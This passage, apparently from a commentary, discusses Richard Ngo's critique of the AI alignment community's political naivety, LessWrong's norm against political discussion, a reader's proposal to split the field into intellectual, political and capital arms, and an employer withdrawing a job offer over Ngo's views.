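Ngo uses himself as an example. While writing the series, he reread an old post by Adam Shimi about the lack of criticism of AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he feared the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. Few people have admitted downvoting a post about power and explained why. Ngo's account supports the claim that LessWrong users discouraged such writing, but his reason had nothing to do with "Politics is the Mind-Killer." He also says he found no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from the years when Christiano worked there. He calls such silence normal for an employee, but thinks a leader of a movement has to do better.

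*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a LessWrong post about the series, quotes part of a list of mistakes that Ngo says the community is still making. One is that people give up clear thinking about politics in order to conform, as they once did with AI. He compares this to his experience with mainstream AI researchers, who would sometimes admit in conversation that a dangerous AI was possible in principle and then go back to their usual work.

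Some readers proposed simpler explanations, including that advancing AI capabilities may have been much easier than making AI safe. If so, the community could have done badly without making any avoidable mistake. Wei Dai thought Ngo was too kind to the early community, because MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps one philosopher. Another reader said that many people Ngo wanted to convince believed the world was better off with Anthropic, and asked him to compare events with what would have happened without it. Ngo says he can't confidently judge whether faster progress was bad for the world. He is more confident that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended shouldn't have great power.

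### A reply that favors working with power

Ngo asked the community to adopt better norms and hold its leaders to account. A LessWrong user replied in a separate post that this repeats the error Ngo had identified. The user agreed that the field is politically naive and has refused to deal with real power, but thought better norms would have little effect on governments and investors. The user proposed dividing the field into an intellectual arm, a political arm and a capital arm. The intellectual arm would have authority over the other two, which would promote its ideas to people who can act on them.

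The user suggested that researchers talk to people who have regulated nuclear power and biotechnology, learn from finance and epidemiology how to argue about risks to a whole society, and appeal to insurers, who already put a price on hazards. Others should work out how to make companies pay for the dangers they create, and how to enforce it, the user wrote. The user conceded that industries capture regulators, but argued that even a flawed regulator has more influence than a blog post with excellent norms.

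That last point is persuasive, and it addresses state capacity and political economy more directly than Ngo's series does. But the user doesn't explain how the thinkers would keep their authority over people who control the money. Ngo's history is largely about researchers who joined powerful organizations to guide them and ended up defending what those organizations wanted. Suppose an insurer pays a safety institute to estimate the risk from a new model, and an honest estimate would make the insurer lose its largest customer. The institute would need a rule about publishing the estimate, and colleagues who would notice if it broke the rule, so it would still depend on the norms that the user considers secondary.

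Ngo and the user also mean different things by political thinking. Ngo mainly wants researchers to say what they believe about contested subjects and powerful people, while the user wants them to understand laws, markets and officials. A person could study those for years without covering anything in Ngo's curriculum.

### An employer's decision and a forum's norm

Ngo holds LessWrong's norm partly responsible. In an earlier comment, he said the community had tried to seek the truth but was scared of the culture war and "blocked that off," and that various harms followed when the culture war spread everywhere. He also criticized the site's best-known writing on institutions, saying Yudkowsky's work on inadequate equilibria showed an extraordinary lack of curiosity about how civilization became inadequate. He thought Mowshowitz did better than almost all rationalists but had never asked how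 the system came to be run by liars. A commenter defended Mowshowitz, citing his series on mazes and his theory that US health officials were trying to avoid short-term blame.

The same commenter said he had paid little attention to online censorship because, until recently, nobody had presented it to him as an important trend. Ngo answered that this is how it looks when something diverts a community's attention. He may be right, but it would look the same if the community had overlooked the subject for ordinary reasons, so this doesn't show that the norm was responsible.

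LessWrong's rules played no part in the withdrawal of the offer. Ngo published his complaint on the site, where users argued for days about immigration, race and named individuals. Some voted harshly, and one comment about whether Ngo's views were reprehensible fell to −61. The employer said it withdrew the offer because it feared guilt by association, a concern Hubinger had raised in 2019. An organization could act on that fear even if Yudkowsky had never written about politics.

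Ngo's comparison with early LessWrong also complicates his case against the norm. He told readers that the most productive research environments welcome strange ideas, as early LessWrong did. But early LessWrong also discouraged political argument, and its members evidently thought freely about AI while avoiding the topic of elections. Ngo could reply that the norm became harmful later, once governments and voters began to affect what happens to AI, which would fit his complaint about the culture war.

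Ngo said the episode would not make him less vocal, but that such decisions make it risky for younger researchers with less money to follow the truth wherever it leads. The decision could also deter work well beyond his own subjects. A graduate student who wants to explain why a particular agency failed to regulate an AI company may hear only that Resolution dropped someone over politics, and choose a safer topic. By Ngo's account, though, Irving's main concern was the tweets, and nobody at Resolution objected to research on how governments work.
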